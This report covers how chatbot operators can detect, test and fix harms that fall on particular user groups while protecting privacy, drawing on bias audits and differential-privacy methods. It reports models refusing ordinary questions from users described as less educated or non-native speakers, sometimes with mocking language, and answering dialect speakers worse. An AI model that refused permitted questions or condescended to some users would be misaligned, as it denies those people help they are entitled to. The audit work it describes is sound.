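The search was easier than it would be for a chatbot because the tool clustered students by the same three characteristics that determined most of their score, so it was almost bound to find clusters with different scores. More importantly, the worst cluster contained a disproportionate number of students with a non-European background, which required outside data to establish.

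Even so, the cluster was a poor substitute for students with a non-European background. By the table's estimates, only about 35% of these students were in cluster 3, and just over half were in cluster 2. If background made no difference to scores within a cluster, the formula would have labelled about 28% of them high risk, compared with 18% of the others. That gap is much smaller than the one between the clusters.

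### Vulnerability as a situation

Cluster search is useful for detecting vulnerability, which is often temporary and matches no demographic category. A confident 40-year-old may be vulnerable for a few weeks after a death in the family. An operator can count conversations that show such a situation instead of marking the account "vulnerable", which would store a sensitive label that soon becomes wrong.

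| Situation | What to count | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Bereavement | Conversations in which the user mentions a recent loss of their own | Fiction, or a lawyer settling an estate |
| Acute distress | Statements that the user is panicking or cannot cope now | Exaggeration, or a quotation from someone else |
| Isolation | Statements that the user has nobody else to ask | A traveller alone for one night |
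| Low literacy | Repeated requests for simpler wording, or instructions misread | A second language, or a confusing answer |
| Cognitive impairment | The same question again soon after an answer, with no sign of remembering it | A lost connection, or another person on a shared account |

The last two rows count difficulties in a conversation, not diagnoses. If people who repeatedly ask for simpler wording get dangerous medication advice more often, the operator can make the answers clearer without knowing whether they ask because of poor schooling, dementia or tiredness.

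Counting situations also measures the harm more accurately. Suppose bereaved users face a 2% monthly risk of a harmful reply for two months after a death and a 0.4% monthly risk for the rest of the year. If the operator labels them "bereaved" for the whole year, their average monthly risk is (2 × 2% + 10 × 0.4%) / 12, or about 0.67%, which hides most of the increase.

The table lists situations someone has already thought of. A cluster search can add to it, for example by finding a high harm rate among people who write at night while caring for a sick relative. The operator can then define that situation and track it with a fixed classifier. Neither method will find people who never mention their circumstances and whose behaviour looks ordinary.

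### False leads

The cluster with the highest harm rate may rank highest only by chance. Holstege and colleagues ran simulations in which the true outcome was the same everywhere. The clusters still had substantially different outcomes in the data used to form them, but not in new data. An operator could therefore form clusters from one month's conversations and measure their harm rates in the next.

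In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) applied a stricter check to errors by the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. They listed properties of the questions in advance, such as length, and compared error rates between questions with and without each property. They then shuffled the properties at random among the questions to see how large a difference chance could produce. They counted a pattern as confirmed only if its difference exceeded what chance could produce and it reappeared in separate data with a difference of at least ten percentage points.

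In a test of 160 questions about linked tables, the model failed on 65% of the questions that required a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others, and the check confirmed this difference. On samples from two public benchmarks, SliceLine, an existing search method, found groups with high error rates, but the check confirmed none of the 48 properties the researchers tested.

The check may have missed real differences. In simulations with samples of the same size (115 to 160 questions), it confirmed real differences of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. It confirmed them about 80% of the time only when they were 36 to 47 points. A chatbot operator has far more data overall, but may have only a few hundred conversations in a small cluster.

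A cluster can also have a high harm rate because its topic is hard. If 3% of answers about drug interactions are dangerous regardless of who asks, the operator should fix them, but they are not evidence that one group gets worse treatment. To look for a group difference, the operator has to compare users who ask about the same topic.

Most flags for a rare harm may be false, so the cluster with the most flags could easily be one full of horror stories. Both training methods are also vulnerable to wrong labels. When Lahoti and colleagues deliberately corrupted labels in the income data, robust optimisation performed much worse once more than 20% were wrong. They had set the minimum group share at 20%, so wrong labels alone could fill the worst-off group. Reviewers should check a sample of a cluster's flagged conversations before acting on it.

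### Groups that the search misses

Clustering cannot reveal a harmed group that is spread evenly across clusters. If the 5% of users at higher risk in the opening example made up 5% of every cluster, each cluster would have the same harm rate as the whole service.

Recent studies give some evidence of how often these searches succeed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods can recover well-known failures of image classifiers with high precision, and that its new method does better on several benchmarks. The new method works on classifiers that first identify concepts a person can understand, such as "dark skin", and then use them to choose a label. It clusters the classifier's mistakes by those concepts, so it can explain a cluster by the concepts that most affect which mistakes belong to it. Some clusters reflect noise, so the researchers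 rank the clusters by how consistent their mistakes are and how similar their cases are.

Chatbots don't normally work through a fixed list of concepts, so an operator would need another way to explain its clusters. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, notes that groups found without patient data may be real but "clinically opaque", meaning doctors can't tell what the patients have in common.

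These successes involve images or the Dutch student data, and the researchers already knew which groups to look for. They are weak evidence that a search would find an unknown group in chatbot conversations, where the relevant trait may leave little trace in the text.

### Naming a cluster

Describing a cluster can bring back the demographic guessing that the search was meant to avoid. Suppose the worst cluster contains questions about night shifts, visa renewals and sending money abroad. An analyst might call it "migrant workers", although the cluster could also include employers, students and relatives. A language model asked for a title could make the same guess. Konforti and colleagues warn that explanations from a separate model may be inaccurate or carry that model's biases.

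A safer title is "questions about visas and money transfers", which describes the conversations and is specific enough to guide a repair. To find out whether migrants are worse off, the operator needs separate evidence, such as a voluntary survey. Holstege and colleagues likewise treat clusters as a starting point for human experts, because the tool alone can't establish unlawful discrimination.

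Fixing a problem for a cluster may not fix it for the demographic group that the cluster stands in for. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018), in *Proxy Fairness*, tested a similar substitution on a system that recommends local businesses. They wanted the system to recommend small, medium and large businesses at the right rates, but in place of size they used the number of photos that users had posted of each business. This adjustment reduced the average error across the three sizes from 9.3 to 6.6 percentage points, whereas adjusting by actual size reduced it to 0.3.

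## Confirming a suspected gap with controlled tests

Monitoring can show that one group gets harmful answers more often than another, but not whether the chatbot responds differently to the same request from that group. An operator can test this by sending the chatbot the same requests from constructed users, changing only one cue about the person asking, such as their name, dialect, stated age or fluency in English, and comparing the answers.

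Suppose an operator's logs show dangerous answers to 2% of medicine questions in African American English and 1% of those in standard American English. The operator writes several thousand questions in both dialects, keeping the symptoms and doses the same, and sends each version in a new conversation. Reviewers grade the answers without knowing which version produced them. If the failure rates are again 2% and 1%, the dialect is enough to cause the gap. If both are 1%, the gap in the logs probably comes from what people ask or from errors in the classifier.

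### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A test's result can depend on which demographic cue the tester picks. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) started from 501 requests for advice about health, salaries and the law. They signalled the user's race or gender through a first name, earlier conversations by real people, or an explicit note such as "User is a Black male". For race, they also rewrote requests in African American English. This produced 14.8 million prompts for GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models. The right answer never depended on race or gender, so they counted any difference between groups as bias.

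The cues often disagreed. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with differences too large to attribute to chance. A test with a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. But the majority may be wrong, since real users may reveal their group mostly through the cues in the minority.

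One reason for the disagreement is that some cues barely suggest a group to the model. When asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 99.3% of the explicit notes about Black users, but for only 9.7% of the requests in African American English and under 2% of the conversation histories. A cue can also change the answers without leading the model to infer a group. OLMo2, one of the open models, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three. It may have been reacting to sentence length or informal grammar. An operator that finds a dialect gap should therefore report it as worse answers to messages in African American English, not to Black users.

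Stating an identity and writing in a dialect can have opposite effects on how often a model refuses. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open models to complete sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black. When the instruction was in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, refusals fell almost to zero, but the answers were more negative about sensitive subjects. A test that counted only refusals would have missed the more negative answers. However, the dialect prompts began by asking for help and the standard prompt did not, which may explain part of the difference.

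In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning, but one was in African American English and the other was in a different dialect. The models rated the African American English tweets more negatively, and the gap grew when they saw both tweets together. Rating tweets separately is closer to how a chatbot answers one user at a time, and rating them side by side is closer to how a hiring tool ranks job applicants.

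Other recent tests also found effects that varied between models and cues. In *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of AI tutors, explicit statements of identity affected GPT-5-mini more than names did, while the opposite was true for LLaMA-3.1-8B. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that signs of race, gender and age in users' writing consistently influenced answers about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries.

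*Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) tested stated age by adding the line "user is a teen" to requests for recommendations. The model Qwen3.5-4B followed child-safety standards less well when the request lacked a warning word such as "explicit" or "vulgar". This held for every description of age the researchers tried, from "child" to "sophomore in high school". An operator that tested only obviously risky requests would overestimate how well its chatbot protects teenagers.

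### The 2024 designs

These tests build on three studies from 2024, whose results describe models that companies have since replaced.

For *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI replayed the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations as if the user had a different first name. It used only opening messages because a different reply could have changed what the user wrote next. To limit how many private chats people read, OpenAI removed identifying details and had GPT-4o compare each pair of answers and label whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. OpenAI hid which answer went with which name because GPT-4o had labelled nearly every difference as harmful when given that information.

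Some pairs look stereotyped by chance. Suppose a chatbot suggests an engineering project half the time and a teaching project the other half, whatever the user's name. In 25% of pairs, the man will get engineering and the woman teaching, and in another 25% the reverse will happen. OpenAI subtracted the reverse rate from the stereotyped rate, which leaves zero in this example.

For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, this net rate was below 0.1% in random English chats and below 1% in each of 66 common tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when writing stories. OpenAI found no significant differences in accuracy or other measures of quality. GPT-4o's ratings matched people's well for gender (a correlation of 0.86) but poorly for comparisons of Hispanic and white names (0.34), so the racial results are less reliable.

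In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) asked 12 models to judge people from short texts. In imaginary trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. In imaginary murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% and 22.8%, respectively. Results were broadly consistent between texts that were translations of each other, which isolate the effect of dialect, and unrelated tweets, which also reflect what speakers of each dialect write about. But the study measured judgements about people, and a model that judges a speaker harshly might still answer that person's medicine question correctly.

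In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 all gave fewer correct answers to questions about common misconceptions when the biography described a user who had little education or was not a native English speaker. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% without a biography, and 43.74% of its refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language. Country alone had a less consistent effect. Among highly educated users, Claude did worse for Iranians, but GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences between countries.

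### How many conversations a test needs

The number of conversations depends on the failure rates the operator wants to tell apart. It also depends on the significance level, which is the chance of reporting a gap when none exists, and on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real one. For each group,

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates. For a 5% significance level z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power z₂ is 0.84. To separate 1% from 2%, the operator needs 2.8² × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.01², or about 2,300 conversations per group. With only 500 per group, it would detect this gap about a quarter of the time, so finding no significant difference would mean little. Separating 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500 per group.

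Testing many groups and subjects produces false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant even if no gap exists. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each comparison is tested at 0.25%. That raises z₁ to 3.02 and the required sample to about 4,400 conversations per group.

Grading errors also increase the number of conversations a test needs. If a classifier catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers, true failure rates of 1% and 2% appear as 2.9% and 3.8%. A single comparison at the 5% level then needs about 6,500 conversations per group instead of 2,300.

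Comparing the two versions of each request as a pair can reduce the number of requests needed. If every request that fails for the user with the lower failure rate also fails for the other user, about 800 pairs are enough to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate. The requests still have to vary, because asking one question 2,300 times tests only that question.

### What constructed users leave out

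A test that sends a single message from a constructed user can't reproduce harms that develop over weeks, such as emotional dependence, because the user has no history with the chatbot. Testers can pose as users for several days, as Common Sense Media's testers did with teenage accounts, but this gives far fewer independent cases.

Tests on empty accounts also miss the effects of memory features. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), adding a user profile to the model's memory significantly changed scores on emotional understanding for 11 of 15 models, mostly for the worse. Results also depend on how a cue reaches the model. In OpenAI's study, rates of harmful gender stereotypes were roughly twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from the user's custom instructions.

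Realistic chat histories make it harder to isolate why an answer changed. One history that Tonneau and colleagues used contained a question about converting a Cadillac to electric power, so a change in the answer could reflect the earlier chat's topic or its vocabulary. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) partly avoids this problem by changing one feature of a medical case at a time. One version swaps the patient's gender, while another makes the patient sound less certain.

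Many researchers test models through a developer interface, which may lack the instructions and filters in the consumer app. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) instead tested the real product, using the slower method of typing questions by hand into Amazon's shopping app and marking each answer from the assistant, Rufus, for errors and signs of uncertainty.

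Constructed users may also reflect the tester's stereotypes. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their model-written biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) instructs its simulated children aged 6 to 11 to write without capitals or commas and to trust everything the chatbot writes. A chatbot could protect these simulated children and still fail a ten-year-old who punctuates carefully. Model-written dialect has the same weakness. Two native speakers checked the model-written texts in Nigerian varieties of English used in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), but the paper warns that the texts still reflect what the model has learned about those varieties. Real messages from willing members of the group are better test material.

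### When answers should differ

A difference between groups is appropriate when the right answer depends on the trait and the chatbot has good evidence of it. A suicidal user in Warsaw should get a Polish crisis line. Someone who mentions being pregnant may need different advice about a medicine, and a user who gives their age as 13 should not get the romantic roleplay available to adults. A controlled test has to leave out such cases or grade each version against its own correct answer. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a test of medical triage, removed cases that involved pregnancy, prostate cancer and other sex-specific conditions before swapping patients' gender.

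A name is usually poor evidence of what a person wants. For example, OpenAI's study found that a model might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name.

Differences in style are harder to judge. Simpler wording helps a user who asks for it or has misunderstood an earlier answer. But Claude sometimes refused to answer less educated users because a question's terms seemed too technical for them, even though it gave other users the correct answer. A plain explanation would have been appropriate instead. Under the grading instructions in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a model rates only how much two answers differ in substance. This works for detecting wrong or missing information, but it would miss a mocking tone in a correct answer, so tone needs a separate grade.

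### From suspicion to correction

An operator can go from a suspicious statistic to a fix in five steps. If individual answers are plainly dangerous, such as one that recommends a lethal dose, the operator should correct them immediately and investigate the gap afterwards.

1. Re-check the labels. People who know the group's language or dialect grade a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations. Haq and Saldías cite research in which automated filters disproportionately flagged African American English, so the classifier itself may have produced the gap.
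2. Repeat the measurement on new data. A gap that stood out among dozens in one month may disappear in the next.
3. Test the cause. The operator should use several cues that real users give and report the result for each, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend. If no cue changes the answers, it should look at what the group asks about. A chatbot that handles questions about visas badly needs better answers on visas, whoever is asking.
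4. Correct the behaviour for everyone where possible. If the chatbot leaves out the maximum dose when a question is in poor English, the operator can train it to state the dose in every such answer. It then doesn't need to guess who has trouble with English.
5. Measure again, with new test requests and in live conversations. The operator should check the failure rate in each group as well as the gap, since a gap can also close because the better-served group starts getting worse answers.

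Corrections may work only under the conditions used in training. Kondapally and colleagues trained a model to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. The training narrowed the gap for some traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the improvement was inconsistent when the model saw them side by side.

Live results may also improve less than test results. Suppose a repair removes a 1-point gap between constructed users but reduces the gap in live conversations only from 1 point to 0.6. More than half of the original live gap then has some other cause, and the operator has to return to the third step.

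## Limiting what subgroup inference reveals about people

An operator without demographic data may have a model guess each user's age, gender or ethnicity in order to compare groups. Each guess creates information about a person who did not provide it. That information can be wrong, leak, become evidence in a lawsuit or end up in an advertising system. The operator can reduce these risks by deleting the guesses as soon as it has counted them and by adding random noise to the totals it releases.

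### How much a conversation gives away

In an early test, described in *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the public Reddit comments of 520 users and asked for eight traits, including age, location and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labellers. When the researchers removed place names and similar details, GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right, down from about 86%. The researchers had inferred the correct answers from the same profiles and kept only those they were fairly sure of, so the test favoured people whose posts contain usable clues.

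Later studies examined chatbot conversations. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* used 1,057 donated ChatGPT histories from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, whose owners had stated their age, gender and country. The researchers removed messages that openly stated demographic traits, then had a freely downloadable model guess those traits from the remaining messages. The scores below combine precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1.

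| Trait | Model's score | Score for always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age, in four bands | 0.51 | 0.23 |

When the model correctly inferred a person's country or gender, it usually needed only the first 5% of their messages. But it identified 89% of the men and only 50% of the women, often because it treated technical questions as a sign that the writer was a man. It placed about half of the Pakistani participants in other countries, often the United States or Britain. Brazilians were easier to place because they wrote in Portuguese. The model put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age band.

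Even one conversation can reveal a lot about a user. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 240 users, with profiles from an American health survey and instructions to keep personal details private. From each conversation alone, another model could recover 33% to 41% of a 21-trait profile, and its first guesses were right 76.5% of the time. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive mental-health trait. Real people may reveal more or less than a model that has a whole profile in its instructions.

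When models guess wrong about a user, it is often because they treat a passing remark as a lasting trait. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), human annotators rejected or doubted 1,225 traits that a model had inferred, mostly from real chats. In 53.9% of these cases, the model had generalised from narrow or one-off evidence. In another 16.1%, it had confused the user with the subject of the task or with a fictional character.

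### Where a guess can end up

Chatbots already store guesses of this kind to personalise their answers. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* found personal health information in 21.31% of 179,057 donated conversations, and reports that ChatGPT's memory sometimes recorded a temporary symptom as a permanent diagnosis. Users had not explicitly requested over 95% of the saved memory entries. That figure may be somewhat high, because the researchers counted a request only if it resembled a listed phrase such as "remember this". An operator that marks an account "in crisis" after one bad night would create a similarly misleading record.

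Stored labels are also subject to court orders. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in copyright cases brought by news publishers. A similar order could cover a table of inferred ethnicities, even if the operator had promised to delete it by a certain date.

Inferred traits are also likely to be used in advertising. *Inferential Privacy Leakage* warns that chatbots with advertisements could use them to decide who sees offers of credit, housing or jobs. People the model misclassifies, such as women who write software, might then miss offers meant for them.

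The product's behaviour can also reveal a label. ChatGPT's teenage version shows no advertisements, refuses romantic roleplay and displays the account's age category in the settings, so someone who borrows a user's phone could work out how OpenAI has classified that user.

Parental alerts pass an inference about a child to another person. One alert in Common Sense Media's tests told a parent that a child's prompt "may be related to suicide or self-harm". One of the invented teenagers in those tests, a 14-year-old with an abusive father, wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. An alert to the wrong parent could put a real child in that position in more danger.

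### The price of correcting an age guess

If ChatGPT wrongly places an adult in the teenage version, the adult has to pass Persona's selfie or document check to leave it. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days of verification, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI's help page gives no deletion date for that information and refers to the general privacy policy. Users may cover the number on a document before uploading it.

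Verification also turns off age prediction, so a person who dislikes being profiled can stop it by providing more exact information about their age than the model had inferred. They can instead email OpenAI an objection.

Deleting age-verification records quickly limits what a thief could take. In the earlier example of a service with one million users, 5% of them minors, the age predictor wrongly flagged 58,800 adults. If half of them verify their age over a year, the service's verification company handles 29,400 scans or documents. If the company deletes each one after seven days, it holds about 560 at a time instead of accumulating all 29,400 by the end of the year.

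In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that attackers had breached a customer-service contractor and may have obtained photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages. A deletion rule therefore has to cover the whole appeals process, including any passport photo that a user emails to the support desk.

### Counting without keeping the guesses

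To measure a gap, the operator needs four totals: harmed and unharmed users, inside and outside the group. It can obtain them without leaving a label on any account:

1. Software replaces each account number in a sample with a random code that it uses for this analysis only.
2. One team runs the age model and produces a list of codes and age labels.
3. Another team runs the harm classifier and produces a list of codes and harm labels.
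4. A program that neither team can inspect while it runs joins the lists and releases the four totals.
5. The program deletes the codes and both lists, including backups and debugging files.

The team that changes the product receives only the totals, so it can't use the guesses to treat individual accounts differently. For the fourth step, the operator could use secure multi-party computation, one of the safeguards Bogen lists. This cryptographic method lets two parties analyse their combined data without either seeing the other's data.

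Deleting the labels achieves little if the conversations remain, because anyone with access to the text can run the model again. The operator should therefore also limit how long it keeps the conversation logs. Deletion makes errors harder to find later, so the operator needs to keep the exact version of the model and a test set from volunteers.

An outside partner can separate the two kinds of knowledge more firmly. In 2020 the rental site Airbnb started Project Lighthouse with the civil-rights group Color Of Change to measure whether guests' perceived race affected their chances of getting a booking. A contractor judged perceived race from profile photos and first names. Airbnb then joined these judgements to booking records that it had made too coarse to single out one guest. It reported that in 2021, guests perceived as Black succeeded in booking 91.4% of the time, and guests perceived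 as white 94.1%. Perceived race was the right variable because hosts saw the same names and photos.

The contractor still had to see people's faces, so the arrangement depends on the contractor's security and contract. The EU AI Act's exception for bias detection appears to rule out such transfers of sensitive data. A clean room, like the one in OpenAI's 2025 usage study, avoids the transfer by letting analysts run calculations on matched data without exporting individual records.

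### Randomised response

A service can also ask people about a trait without learning any one person's answer, using a technique from 1965 called randomised response. Suppose a service asks 10,000 users whether they are under 18, and each user's device tosses a virtual coin. On heads, the device sends the true answer. On tails, it tosses again and sends "yes" for heads or "no" for tails.

A minor's device sends "yes" 75% of the time and an adult's 25% of the time, so a single "yes" proves little. The service can still calculate the total:

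share of minors = (share of "yes" answers − 0.25) / 0.5

If 30% of the answers are "yes", about 10% of the users are minors. The margin of error is 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for direct answers, so the service needs about nine times as many people for the same precision. To measure a gap in harm, the service would compare the answers of harmed and unharmed users, but it may have too few harmed users for a precise comparison.

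The device has to keep sending the same answer. If it tossed new coins every week, a year of answers would contain about 39 "yes" answers from a minor and 13 from an adult, which would reveal which user is the minor. The method also cannot correct for users who lie to the device, although a child who trusts the method has less reason to lie.

Randomised response is a form of local differential privacy, in which the device adds noise to the data before sending it to the operator. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) explains that the strength of the protection depends on a number called epsilon (ε). Any message the device sends is at most e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under another. Here the ratio is 75 to 25, or 3, so epsilon is about 1.1.

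### Differential privacy with numbers

An operator that already has the data can count first and add noise to the total, which costs much less accuracy. Let x and x′ be two datasets that differ only by one person's data. A method M satisfies differential privacy if, for every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) in E]

Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular person is in the data. After seeing the published result, the neighbour can be at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) sure, which is 51% when ε is 0.04, 73% when ε is 1 and 99.3% when ε is 5.

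The usual noise for a count comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Its standard deviation is

√2 × s / ε

where s is the most that one user can add to the count. Suppose the true count is 20 harmful conversations and epsilon is 1. If each user can add only one conversation, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and the published number will fall between 17 and 23 about 95% of the time. If each user can add 50, the standard deviation is about 71, and the published number could easily be −100 or 150. Counting harmed users instead of conversations solves the problem, since one person then adds at most one.

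With this method, an operator can sometimes publish a figure that a minimum cell size would hide. In the earlier Icelandic example, 20 of 500 users suffered harm, and a minimum of 50 cases kept the figure out of the report. If the operator split an epsilon of 1 evenly between the number of cases and the size of the group, the published rate would usually be between about 2.8% and 5.2%, still far above the English rate of 0.5%.

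Repeated reports weaken the guarantee. If an operator publishes a monthly table at an epsilon of 1, the yearly total is 12 for someone who appears in every table. Keeping the yearly total at 1 would raise the standard deviation of the noise in each monthly count to about 17, which is too much for a count of 20. A small group might therefore get only one useful figure a year. Splitting a single table by country doesn't increase the total epsilon as long as each user appears under only one country.

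### Urania and what it loses

Clio relies on minimum cluster sizes and redaction, which give no mathematical guarantee of privacy. In *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, Razeghi (2026) reports that the CLIOPATRA study showed that an attacker who plants conversations can make a system of this kind disclose information from someone else's. A rule that a cluster must contain many accounts offers little protection if the attacker controls most of them.

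Google's *Urania* produces similar descriptions with differential privacy:

1. A model summarises each conversation, and software turns the summary into a list of numbers, as in Clio.
2. A noisy version of k-means finds the centres of the clusters, and software assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
3. Software adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that fall below a threshold.
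4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords each from a fixed list of about 200. Software counts the keywords and adds noise scaled to five, the most that one conversation can contribute.
5. A model writes the description from the top keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

A name in someone's chat can't appear in the description unless it is already on the keyword list, but much of the other detail is lost too. The researchers ran Urania and a simplified, noise-free version of Clio on a public collection of chats and measured how many of Clio's topics Urania also captured.

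| Setting | Epsilon for clustering | Epsilon for keywords | Topics captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | None | None | 90.7% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 72.3% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 27.1% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 7.8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at very low privacy to 300 at high privacy. Moving from very low to low privacy removed only 11% of the clusters but 36% of the topic coverage. The researchers suspect that the method systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, though they could not tell which. Conversations about harms to small groups are obvious candidates because there are few of them.

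Even the "high privacy" setting gives a fairly weak formal guarantee. Choosing the keyword list and measuring cluster sizes each add 1 to epsilon, bringing the total to about 5. In the worst case, the neighbour in the example could then become 99.3% sure. However, Urania resisted a simple attack better than the noise-free system did.

Google has since used Urania with a much stricter guarantee on much more data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Gemini. The total epsilon was at most 0.04, and the paper still reported about 800 clusters. The noise ruled out precise comparisons of how people worded their requests. An epsilon of 0.04 is better suited to measuring broad patterns of use than rare harms, since using all of it directly on one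 count would add noise with a standard deviation of about 35.

In both studies, the privacy guarantee covers a single conversation. For someone with 50 conversations in the data, an epsilon of 0.04 becomes 2. Razeghi's method protects all of a user's texts together by limiting the user's total contribution. It assigns each text to a few concepts from a list fixed in advance, adds up the user's contributions to all concepts, and scales them down if the sum exceeds a cap. With a cap of 5, a user with 40 conversations about sleep and 10 about self-harm would add 4 to the sleep count and 1 to the self-harm count.

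This keeps the noise moderate, but it also reduces how much a heavy user in serious trouble contributes to the results. The concepts stay the same, so an operator could compare results from month to month, which is difficult with Urania because its clusters change. However, the fixed list of concepts can't reveal a harm that nobody has thought of, and Razeghi tested the method on consumer complaints and reviews, not on chats.

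### Whether to infer at all

Supporters of inference argue that an operator that refuses to check for subgroup harms leaves the harmed groups unprotected. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice mostly to one ethnic group, leaving ethnicity out of the analysis doesn't protect anyone from that advice. Bogen warns that too much deference to privacy can hinder work against discrimination, but she is equally critical of careless data collection.

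Opponents reply that a system built to find a vulnerable group can outlast its purpose. After the study ends, the company still has the code, staff who know how to use it and perhaps a habit of keeping logs for longer. A new owner or an advertising team could then use the model for something else. *Inferential Privacy Leakage* did not test whether a model could infer caste, although its Indian participants had stated theirs, partly because such a test might legitimise caste profiling.

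The disagreement is partly about how much risk a temporary count adds. Anyone who has the conversations can already use an ordinary language model to infer many of the users' traits. That is a good argument for briefly analysing logs that the operator would have kept anyway. The argument fails if the operator keeps the logs longer to measure gaps, or builds a specialised model to infer a trait that could put people in danger, such as sexual orientation in a country that punishes it.

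Inferring subgroup membership is most justified when volunteers, coarse signals and controlled tests have failed to establish whether a serious harm exists. Even then, the operator can limit inference to a sample. If 50,000 conversations are enough to detect a difference in harm between subgroups, the operator has no reason to run inference on 100 million.

### Which aims need a label on the account

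| Aim | Does it need a stored group label? | What is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Measure a gap | No | Temporary guesses, or a sample of volunteers |
| Find the cause | No | Controlled tests with constructed users |
| Correct bad answers | No | A repair that applies to everyone |
| Help a user in crisis | No | The current conversation and the country |
| Alert a parent | No inferred trait | A linked parent account and a sign of danger |
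| Restrict content by age | Yes | A yes-or-no label for "under 18" |

Most of the aims in the table don't require the operator to store which group a person belongs to. Age restrictions do, because the service has to apply them before any harm occurs. But they don't require storing an exact age or a history of the signals used to estimate it, and a service that verifies someone's age could record only that the person is an adult.

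The operator can also keep the age label out of its advertising and personalisation systems, and make each prediction expire after a month unless new evidence supports it. An adult mistaken for a teenager after a week of helping a child with homework would then leave the teenage version when the prediction expired, without having to show identification.
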